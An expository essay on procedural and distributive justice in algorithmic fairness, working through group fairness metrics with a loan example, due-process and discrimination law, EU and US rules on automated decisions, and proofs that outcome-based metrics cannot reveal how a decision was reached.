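# Procedural and Distributive Justice in Algorithmic Fairness

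## Two kinds of justice and the counts used to judge a classifier

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer programs that make or guide decisions about people treat them fairly. Banks use such programs to decide who gets a loan, and many US states and localities use them to estimate which defendants will commit another crime. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists work on the subject, and they often mean different things by "fair". Part of the confusion comes from a distinction older than computing, between the justice of what people end up with and the justice of how that was decided.

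Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She might complain that the bank refuses people like her too often, or that nobody there can tell her how it decided. Either complaint can be sound while the other is groundless. A bank could approve every group of applicants at the same rate and still be unable to explain a single refusal. It could also print its rule on the application form, follow it exactly, and still deny one part of town nearly all credit.

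### Distributive and procedural justice

Refusing too many people like her is a matter of distributive justice, which concerns who receives which benefits and burdens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice*, it applies when an agent has something to hand out and several people have claims on it, and it requires the agent to divide it on a basis that suits the case, which might be need, desert or equality. Aristotle thought that when flutes are scarce, the best players should get them. A lender hands out credit, and the usual criterion is whether the applicant will pay it back.

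Procedural justice concerns how someone reaches a decision, whatever the result. When a bank decides on a loan, for example, it matters whether the applicant had an adequate chance to put her case and whether the bank made her hand over information she found humiliating to reveal. We can answer these questions without knowing whether she got the loan. Replacing one procedure with another that gives the same answer can also be unjust, because the new procedure may treat people worse.

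The two complaints also differ in what it takes to check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, where what a person is due depends on how others fare, from non-comparative ones, where it does not. Checking whether the bank refuses people like her too often requires looking at the other applicants, while her own file is enough to check whether anyone can account for her refusal. But the distinction between comparative and non-comparative complaints only loosely matches the one between outcomes and procedures. An applicant whose file went through a stricter rule than her neighbour's has a comparative complaint about procedure, and an applicant the bank had already promised the money has a non-comparative complaint about the outcome.

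Computer scientists mostly write "fairness" where philosophers write "justice", but both distinguish the distributive kind from the procedural kind. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "distributive fairness" for the outcomes of a decision and "procedural fairness" for the process behind it. They observe that technical work has concentrated on outcomes.

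### The cake, the trial and the gamble

How far a just procedure leads to a just result depends on what is being decided. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three cases that writers on automated decisions still use.

Perfect procedural justice, as Rawls describes it, requires a standard for the right outcome that is independent of any procedure, and a procedure that is certain to meet that standard. His example is dividing a cake among several people, where the fair outcome is equal slices. One person cuts the cake and takes the last slice after everyone else has picked. The cutter will cut equally, because any other division leaves the cutter with the smallest slice. This assumes that the cutter can divide the cake equally and wants as much of it as possible. Rawls thought perfect procedures were rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

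Rawls called a criminal trial a case of imperfect procedural justice because there is a standard for the right result but no procedure that is certain to reach it. The right result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence. Rules of evidence can lead to the right verdict most of the time, but nobody knows how to write rules that always do. A court can follow every rule properly and still convict an innocent person. Rawls attributed such miscarriages of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than human fault.

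In gambling, there is no right result to aim at. If people make a series of fair bets, the cash they hold at the end is fairly distributed, however unequal the amounts. The bets must have zero expected gain, everyone must enter them voluntarily, and nobody may cheat. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, and it requires that people actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of cash could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

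*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, classes the cake and the trial as "impure" cases, in which a procedure is just because of the outcomes it produces. In a pure case, such as the lexicon's example of a lottery, the procedure makes the outcomes just. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on justice gives the example of a coin toss before a match, where neither team has any claim to start.

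Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give procedures and how much to give outcomes. Robert Nozick gave procedures the most weight. On his theory, a distribution of property is just if everyone acquired what they own legitimately, through a chain of gifts and contracts going back to a just first acquisition, no matter how the property ends up distributed. Most other philosophers judge a procedure largely by the results it tends to produce, but allow that it may have some value of its own.

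A loan decision looks most like the trial. There is an independent fact to get right, whether the applicant would repay, and no known procedure gets it right every time. In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, Cangiotti and Loi (2022) model yes-or-no decisions this way. One variable records whether a defendant deserves acquittal, another records whether the court acquits, and an imperfect procedure leaves some mismatches between the two. Cangiotti and Loi deliberately leave out pure procedural justice.

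*Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats automated decision-making as a small model of social institutions and aims for pure procedural justice. It applies Rawls's own requirements to the process that generates the data, so that people of equal talent and willingness have equal prospects and inequalities are arranged to benefit the least advantaged. This stretches Rawls's idea considerably. He thought pure procedural justice could settle who gets what only against a background of just political and economic institutions, which a bank cannot supply by itself. A bank can also check its predictions against an independent standard, whether borrowers repay, while Rawls's example of gambling has no independent standard for the right outcome. Ordinary lending is closer to his example of a trial, although whether the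 people who would repay are the people who ought to get credit is a moral question that can't be settled with repayment records.

### Applicants, outcomes and errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", based on recorded features. For a loan, the features might be income and credit history. In machine learning, programmers supply records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and an algorithm learns the sorting rule from patterns that connect the features with repayment. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the typical result as a score that estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and a threshold above which the applicant is approved.

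The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, the best threshold is one half. Suppose instead that a good loan earns the bank an amount g and a bad one loses it an amount c. Lending to someone who will repay with probability p then has an expected gain of pg − (1 − p)c, which is positive only when p is greater than c / (g + c). A bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one should therefore lend only to people whose probability of repaying is above 80%.

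We can count the mistakes by comparing each applicant's true outcome, Y, with the decision, D. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the applicant is approved and 0 if refused. (Much of the technical literature uses Ŷ, a guess at Y, instead of D.) Each applicant also belongs to group A or B according to a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race or sex for which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

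The bank does not know Y when it decides, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. In other fields, the recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real one. Cangiotti and Loi give the example of arrests, where a data set may record whether the police arrested someone, but what matters morally is whether that person committed the crime. The example below stipulates who would repay.

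Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. In both groups, the classifier approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Each applicant falls under one of four counts, depending on whether they would repay and whether the classifier approves them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
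| False negatives: would repay, refused | 12 | 6 |
| False positives: would not repay, approved | 8 | 14 |
| True negatives: would not repay, refused | 32 | 56 |
| All approved | 56 | 38 |
| All refused | 44 | 62 |

The classifier is right about 80 applicants out of 100 in each group, so on plain accuracy there is nothing to choose between them.

"Positive" here means the favourable answer. In lending it often means the reverse, because many lenders predict default and label it the positive class. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion, and it can change what a metric measures. With default as the positive class, a "true positive" is a defaulter whom the bank correctly refused. Equal true-positive rates would then mean that the bank refuses defaulters equally often in both groups. They would not show whether good borrowers in both groups get loans equally often.

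### Four group fairness metrics

A group fairness metric compares a classifier's decisions or errors between groups. In the formulas below, P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the bank approves. Any further condition after the bar limits the calculation to members of the group who meet it. For example, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the share approved among members of group A who would repay.

**Demographic parity** means equal rates of favourable decisions in each group:

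P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

The bank approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B, so demographic parity fails. The metric can be calculated without knowing who would repay, because Y does not appear in its formula. Some people defend it by arguing that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. Barocas and colleagues add that it is popular partly because it is often the easiest metric to work with mathematically.

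**Equal opportunity** means equal true-positive rates, that is, equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Here 48 of 60 and 24 of 30 are both 80%, so the metric is satisfied. It is based on the idea that people who would repay have an equal claim to a loan regardless of group, and that each false negative denies one of them an opportunity.

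**Equalized odds** keeps that condition and adds equal false-positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

Among those who would not repay, the bank approves 8 of 40 in group A and 14 of 70 in group B. Both rates are 20%, so equalized odds holds as well. Its defenders care about who is harmed by a classifier's mistakes. If the bank refused applicants who would repay twice as often in one group as in the other, equalized odds would fail, even if the overall approval rates matched.

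**Predictive parity** starts from the decision and looks back at the outcome. Among those who get a favourable decision, equal shares in each group must turn out as predicted:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

Of the 56 people approved in group A, 48 would repay, or 86%. Of the 38 approved in group B, 24 would, or 63%. The classifier therefore fails predictive parity, although it approves good borrowers at the same rate in both groups and does the same for bad borrowers. The gap arises because the base rates differ. Group B has 70 applicants who would not repay, against 40 in group A, so approving one in five of them admits 14 people instead of 8. Group B also has fewer good borrowers, so bad borrowers make up a larger share of its approvals. People who favour predictive parity want an approval to imply the same chance of repayment in every group. When base rates differ, this conflicts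 with equalized odds in all but special cases.

The false-positive rate depends on the denominator, and sources define it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness defines it as the wrongly predicted positives out of everyone predicted positive. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, call that quantity by its more usual name, the false discovery rate. Like Barocas and colleagues, they define the false-positive rate as the wrongly predicted positives out of everyone who is truly negative. On this usual definition, the bank's false-positive rate is 20% in both groups. On the encyclopedia's, it is 14% in group A (8 of 56) and 37% in group B (14 of 38). Two people using the same term could therefore disagree about whether the bank treats the groups equally.

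Researchers have proposed dozens of such metrics, but Barocas and colleagues argue that essentially only three are different. Independence means that the decision has no statistical connection with the group, which for a yes-or-no decision is the same as demographic parity. Separation allows a connection only through the true outcome, which gives equalized odds, with equal opportunity as a weaker version. Sufficiency means that once the decision is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the outcome. Carey and Wu classify predictive parity under sufficiency, but strictly it is only half of the requirement. For a yes-or-no decision, full sufficiency also requires that the same share of refused people would have repaid in each group. The example doesn't meet this condition, since 12 of the 44 people refused in group A would have repaid (27%), against 6 of 62 in group B (10%).

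Exact equality is rare in real data, so researchers report the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues measure demographic parity by the difference between the approval rates, which is 0.18 for this bank. They measure equalized odds by the average of the gaps in the true-positive and false-positive rates, which is zero here. Others prefer the ratio of the approval rates, which is 38/56, or 0.68. Wang and colleagues class demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds as measures of distributive fairness. Their list does not include predictive parity, which can be calculated from the same table of counts.

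### Transparency, explanation and verifiability

The woman who wants to know how the bank decided needs different terms. Transparency means the bank discloses its rule or the reasons for its decisions. An explanation is an account of what produced the result in one case. Verifiability means someone outside the bank can check whether it applied the stated rule to the facts of the case.

People disagree about what an explanation should include. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness lists several options. The bank might describe the data behind the classifier or publish audits of its accuracy. It might tell the applicant which factors mattered most in her case, or what she could change to get a different answer. The choice depends partly on why she is owed an explanation. If the purpose is to let her find and correct mistakes, she needs the facts the bank relied on, in enough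 detail to recognise a wrong one. If the bank owes her an explanation as a matter of respect, it owes her one even when there is no mistake to find.

Suppose the bank provides transparency by publishing its rule, which is to lend to anyone with an income above $30,000 and no missed payment in the past two years. It then gives the applicant an explanation by telling her that it refused the loan because of a missed payment last March. She still couldn't tell whether the bank's computer ran the published rule, or whether the missed payment was in her file or a stranger's. If an outside auditor can take her file, apply the published rule and reach the same refusal, she has verifiability too.

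## The legal rules on fair procedure and on unequal outcomes

The applicant wants to see the bank's rule, its reasons and her own file. Courts have long required such things of public officials. English judges developed two rules of fair procedure, which they called natural justice: a decision-maker must hear the other side, and nobody may judge their own case.

*Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863) applied the first rule, the right to be heard. A builder had started a house in London without giving the local board the notice required by statute. The statute allowed the board to pull the house down, and it did so without warning him. The court still held the board liable because it should have let him explain himself first.

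The second rule applies even when nobody suspects a wrong result. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's decree for a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. The House then considered the merits itself and also ruled for the company.

The American counterpart is due process. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal government and the states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without it. Neither amendment binds private banks, whose duties to applicants come mostly from statutes.

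### From Goldberg to Mathews

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that due process required officials to hold a hearing before they stopped someone's welfare payments. The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the recipient had to get timely notice of the reasons, a chance to confront hostile witnesses and argue in person, and permission to bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide solely on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. The Court required a spoken hearing partly because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper.

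Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited that reasoning. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him in a letter that he no longer appeared to be disabled. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency then stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterward, but he argued that due process entitled him to one before the benefits stopped.

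The Court rejected his argument after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that the extra safeguards would cost.

On the first factor, the Court thought a disabled worker usually needed the money less than a welfare recipient did, because disability benefits did not depend on poverty, though it conceded that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. On the second, it reasoned that disability cases depended mostly on doctors' reports, which can be assessed well in writing, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. On the third, it expected most people to demand a hearing if their payments continued until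 then.

The parties also disputed the error rates. Among people who appealed beyond the first reconsideration, 58.6% won. Of all denials, 12.2% were reversed, or 3.3% excluding the mistakes that the agency corrected at reconsideration. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, and remarked that "bare statistics" rarely give a satisfactory measure of a procedure's fairness. It was particularly concerned that people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misjudged the original file.

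Justice Brennan dissented and called the majority's view of the hardship speculative. He pointed to indications that losing benefits had led to foreclosure on Eldridge's home and repossession of the family's furniture, leaving Eldridge, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed.

### The three factors and an automated benefit cut

Suppose a state uses software to compare the incomes that food-assistance recipients report with employers' wage records. The software stops a recipient's payments whenever the two disagree. Recipients can appeal afterwards, but an appeal takes four months. One recipient asks a court to require the state to send a letter before it stops anyone's payments. The letter would show the wage record that the software relied on and give the recipient ten days to reply.

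Food assistance goes only to people with low incomes, so her interest is closer to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* than to Eldridge's. If she receives $300 a month, a wrong cut withholds $1,200 while she waits for her appeal.

The court next weighs the risk of error, which *Mathews* requires it to judge by typical cases rather than rare exceptions. Suppose the program makes 1,000 cuts a month and 100 of them are wrong, mostly because it has attached a stranger's wages to the recipient's file. The recipient is well placed to spot that mistake, so the letter is quite valuable. If it prevents 80 of the wrong cuts, eligible people keep $96,000 that the state would otherwise have withheld during their appeals.

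Against this, the state must pay $20 a case for the letters and for staff to read the replies, or $20,000 in all. It must also pay ten more days of benefits to the 900 people whose payments it rightly stops. At $100 a person, that adds $90,000, for a total of $110,000.

In purely financial terms, the letter's cost slightly exceeds its benefit. But the Court said in *Mathews* that financial cost alone is not decisive, and four months without grocery money can do a family far more than $1,200 worth of harm. A court would therefore have good grounds to require the letter. The case for a full oral hearing before every cut is weaker, because a recipient can usually show on paper that she never worked for the employer in question.

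The calculation changes if she asks for an expert to find out why the program attaches the wrong records, at a cost of $200,000. That is far more than her own $1,200, but each month's wrong cuts withhold $120,000 in all, so within two months the total at stake exceeds the cost of the examination. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) argued that the *Mathews* test handles this comparison badly. Working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many decisions. A court that weighs one person's claim at a time may never order an examination that would help everyone affected.

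### Accuracy and the right to take part

*Mathews* treats extra procedure largely as a way to reduce mistakes. If that were its only purpose, a sufficiently accurate program would leave little reason to give anyone a hearing. In the 2004 article *Procedural Justice*, the legal philosopher Lawrence Solum compared three models of what makes civil court procedure fair and argued that procedure has value beyond reducing mistakes.

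Under the accuracy model, a procedure is just to the extent that it produces legally correct results. This doesn't fit how courts treat final judgments, which they refuse to reopen even when the judgments can be shown to be mistaken, because disputes have to end. The balancing model allows for this by weighing accuracy against the burdens of litigation. A system that never erred but took up each litigant's whole life would be unacceptable. Under the participation model, the process itself makes a decision fair. Solum rejected this as a complete account because even a scrupulously fair trial can reach an unjust result if crucial evidence is missing, but he thought it included something that the other two models left out.

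Solum's argument starts with someone who has lost a case and has good reason to believe the judgment is wrong. He argued that the judgment can still bind her because she had a right to take part. Its accuracy can't bind her, because in her case it was inaccurate. Nor, on his view, can her satisfaction with the process, since a feeling does not create legitimate authority. Whether people do feel satisfied is a separate question, which psychologists have studied. Solum compared court judgments with legislation. A benevolent dictator's laws would lack the legitimacy of democratic ones, even if they were excellent and citizens would have voted for them.

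Solum argued that the system's getting most cases right may not give her reason to accept the judgment, because her case may be of a type for which the general rules work less well. The same argument applies to the loan applicant. The bank's classifier judges 80 out of 100 applicants correctly, but she can infer little from that about her own case if she has an unusual work history that the bank's records describe poorly.

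Other legal scholars give participation less weight. Robert Bone argued that if courts exist mainly to reach correct outcomes, then good enough outcomes should usually satisfy the demands of dignity too. Bruce Hay and David Rosenberg defended a test of advance consent, under which a procedure is fair to someone who would rationally have agreed to it before the dispute arose. Such a person might well give up a hearing whose burden outweighed its benefit. Solum replied that this depends on what we assume people want. They would give up the hearing if they cared only about money or welfare, but not if they cared above all about having reason to accept decisions that go wrong.

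That reply weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because critics can reject the second assumption as easily as Solum rejects the first. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) takes a stricter position on automated adjudication, holding that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off.

Solum ultimately ranked participation above accuracy. People whom a decision will bind must first have notice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard, or adequate representation where that is impracticable. A court may make allowances for cost only when applying the accuracy principle. He considered this ranking compatible with *Mathews*, since the Court said that some form of hearing must come before a final loss of property and used its balancing test to decide what had to happen before a temporary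 one. The opinion supports that reading, although a hearing a year later would have done little to help a family that had already lost its home.

Solum's argument applies better to governments than to banks. He was explaining why people should obey court judgments, and a decision to end someone's benefits is at least similar because it is an official ruling on what the law entitles her to. A bank that refuses a loan does not order the applicant to do anything. She can still argue that a hearing would correct mistakes or show her respect, but an argument about the authority of courts gives her little support.

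### What the requirements mean for a classifier

The legal requirements are much the same whichever justification one prefers. Each applies both to the program and to the people who run it.

| Requirement | What the classifier must supply | What the office must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A record of each unfavourable result before it takes effect | A letter that discloses the use of the program, the proposed decision and the deadline for replying |
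| Hearing | Inputs that staff can correct, and a way to run the case again | An official who can accept evidence the program never had and depart from its output |
| Impartial decision-maker | A rule and threshold fixed before the case arrives | A reviewer who took no part in the first decision and gains nothing from refusals |
| Reasons | The factors that actually produced this result | A statement of the rule, the facts and the evidence, in terms the person can answer |
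| Review | A log of the inputs, the program version and the output | Access to the log for an appeal body with power to reverse the decision |

The bank's table of approvals and errors contains none of this information.

A hearing is probably the hardest of the five to supply. A classifier uses only the features someone chose to record, and a hearing is partly meant to let a person raise facts nobody thought of. If she missed a payment because she was in hospital, and the program has no field for that, running it again will produce the same refusal, so an official has to be able to take the hospital stay into account.

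The requirement of impartiality also has to be adapted for classifiers, because the people who build or use them may have a financial interest in the result. A contractor might earn a share of the savings from each benefit it helps to cancel, or an agency might set the classifier's threshold to meet its budget. It is also a problem if the official who hears an appeal simply consults the same score, because the appeal then repeats the first decision instead of reviewing it.

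Citron argued that automation had already weakened these protections in government offices. People did not get meaningful notice, so they could not prepare for a hearing, and hearing officers tended to presume the computer was right. An article on The Living Library describes systems that removed people from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and denied others food stamps. Some of the systems it discusses kept no audit trail, so no one could review the law and facts behind a decision.

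Citron's other main charge was that programmers change rules when they turn them into code. A statute might cut off benefits for anyone who refuses a suitable job "without good cause", and a programmer might then give the caseworker a menu of five good causes. Someone with a sixth is entitled to keep her benefits under the statute but would lose them under the program. The public could normally comment on such a list before an agency made it a regulation, but gets no chance to comment when a programmer puts it in the software.

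As a remedy, Citron proposed relying less on individuals fighting their own cases and more on officials actively testing the system. That would suit the faulty wage-matching program, where no recipient can see the errors in other people's files. But it would not give any particular recipient a hearing, and she proposed it only as a partial replacement for adversarial procedure. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) applied both ideas to scoring systems. They wanted regulators to be able to test a system for fairness and accuracy, and individuals to be able to challenge decisions that relied on a score that misclassified them.

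### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main theories of liability, one concerned with process and the other with distribution. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The second, disparate impact, means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. Both are best established in employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

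Disparate treatment regulates process, because it limits the reasons on which an employer may act. This is especially clear under a 1991 amendment, which makes it illegal for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employer's decision, even if other factors would have led to the same decision. If they would have, a court can declare a violation, but it can't award damages or order the employer to hire the applicant.

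A disparate impact claim starts from an unequal distribution of outcomes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and satisfactory test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at much higher rates, and the company had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited them, regardless of the company's intent. The usual inquiry now has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The third step matters for classifiers because a developer can often train several models that predict about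 equally well but select different people.

Federal agencies adopted a rough test for the first step in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under this four-fifths rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule was written for employment, but the same calculation works for lending. The ratio of the bank's approval rates is 38/56, or 68%, so the bank fails the test. To pass, it would have to approve 45 people in group B instead of 38.

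The bank fails the four-fifths rule even though its classifier satisfies equalized odds. The rule is in effect a looser version of demographic parity. Whether applicants would repay matters only if the bank then defends its classifier as a business necessity.

The rule has known weaknesses as a measure. When there are few applicants, one or two decisions can change whether a group passes, so courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. Here the difference is about two and a half standard deviations, which is more than chance would usually produce. The result can also depend on whether approvals or refusals are counted. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 96% of another passes easily, with a ratio of 98%, although it refuses the second group twice as often.

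Closing the gap can violate legal rules about the decision process. The simplest way for the bank to approve seven more people from group B is to lower the threshold for that group alone, which means treating applicants differently because of their group. In employment, the 1991 amendment expressly forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex.

### European rules on automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mostly regulates process. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, where a decision is fully automated, to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on their explicit consent. When a lender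 relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result, which comes close to the old right to be heard.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply if a loan officer genuinely considers the score before deciding. However, the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

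Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further in this respect. It covers significant decisions based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who considers that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The article regulates procedure, and it gives people a right to an explanation but not to a hearing.

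It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation takes effect. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system yet, and the amended text does not settle the point.

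Even after December 2027, some people may have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Under the 2026 regulation, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service by that date only if the systems later undergo significant changes in design. A bank that keeps its old scoring system without such changes therefore appears to be exempt from Article 86. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

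The same regulation also addresses distribution. Checking a classifier for ethnic bias usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU law tightly restricts. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union has now extended that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. This change makes it easier to compare groups but does not limit how large the gap between them may be.

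### American rules and the federal retreat

US credit law entitles a refused applicant to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must generally notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can dispute errors in it. These procedural rules help an applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment, but they don't give her a hearing at the bank or any way to check that the stated reasons are the real ones.

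Regulation B also makes the distribution of outcomes harder to measure. It bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, except for mortgages and in a few other cases, so a bank often has to estimate which group each applicant belongs to before it can do the four-fifths calculation.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, addresses both process and distribution in employers' use of automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of an independent audit, done within the past year, that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so it would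 not itself stop an employer from using a tool with a published ratio of 68%.

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, an executive order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

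All four steps concern distribution, and none legalises disparate treatment. An executive order also cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. A rejected job applicant can still sue under those provisions, but she may have to obtain the employer's selection figures without help from federal investigators.

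## Formal proofs that group metrics do not register how a decision was reached

If the rejected job applicant obtains the employer's selection figures, she will learn how many people it hired from each group but not how it chose them. The bank's table of approvals and errors also omits how the bank made its decisions, as does every metric calculated from such a table.

### Same counts, same score

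The bank's table records each applicant's group, true outcome Y and decision D. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight combinations, and the table shows how many applicants fall under each. The corresponding proportions are the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and the four-fifths rule all compare ratios computed from these eight numbers. Accuracy is computed from the same numbers.

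If a metric depends only on the eight numbers, two systems with the same numbers must get the same score, however else they differ. To complete the argument, we only need two systems that have the same numbers but very different procedures.

Suppose one bank publishes a points rule. An applicant gets a point for an income above $30,000, a point for no missed payment in the past two years and a point for three years in the same job. Anyone with at least two points gets a loan. The bank tells refused applicants which points they lacked, and it corrects mistakes in their files. As in the loan example, the rule approves 48 of the 60 people in group A who would repay and 8 of the 40 who would not. In group B, it approves 24 of the 30 who would repay and 14 of the 70 who would not.

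A second bank, with the same applicants, keeps its rule secret and uses a different rule for each group. It approves people in group A if they have enough savings, and people in group B if they own a recent model of phone. It gives no reasons for its decisions and doesn't correct errors in applicants' files. Savings and phones are also somewhat related to repayment, and this bank happens to approve the same numbers of people as the first: 48, 8, 24 and 14. Both banks therefore get the same score on every metric, and none of the metrics shows that the second bank treats people differently because of a protected attribute.

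The two banks may approve different people, an example of predictive multiplicity. Of the 94 people the first bank approves, the second could refuse up to 40 and still have the same table. Procedures can also differ when every decision is the same. If the first bank stopped publishing its rule and giving reasons, its table would not change.

### Hardt, Price and Srebro's two scenarios

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined equalized odds and equal opportunity and noted that both criteria are "oblivious". An oblivious criterion depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the decision or score, so it ignores what the features mean and how the classifier uses them. They accepted this limitation partly because companies keep their formulas and data private, which often leaves outsiders with only the scores. They also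 wanted to avoid the subjective interpretation or causal assumptions needed to judge the features.

They then constructed two scenarios to show what an oblivious test can miss. In both, applicants are split equally between two groups, and they set the chance of repayment at 88% for members of one group and 12% for members of the other.

In the first scenario, the lender knows each applicant's financial record and a feature that reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. The record is a number that varies randomly around an average of 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would not. The most accurate score is the record plus 1 for members of the group that repays more often, and the record minus 1 for members of the other group. Two people with identical records but from different groups therefore receive scores two points apart. Hardt and colleagues compare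 this to profiling.

In the second scenario, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, and the lender never uses group membership. This does not seem directly discriminatory to Hardt and colleagues.

The two scenarios are constructed to produce exactly the same data. In both, scores have the same spread within each group, and a person with score r repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)). A score of 0.5, for example, means a 73% chance of repayment. In the first scenario, someone from the favoured group reaches 0.5 with a record of −0.5, while someone from the other group needs a record of 1.5. In the second, both have a wealth of 0.5. An oblivious test must produce the same result for both scores, and both fail equalized odds.

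Passing the test, like failing it, does not show how a decision was reached. In the first scenario, the best score that satisfies equalized odds is the financial record alone, so the lender ignores group membership. In the second, it is wealth with a point subtracted for the wealthier group and a point added for the other, so the lender has to use group membership. The data are again identical in both scenarios. Hardt and colleagues concluded that satisfying an oblivious measure does not prove fairness and violating one does not prove unfairness. They saw such measures as a way to find problems that domain experts should investigate.

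### Coin tosses and lotteries

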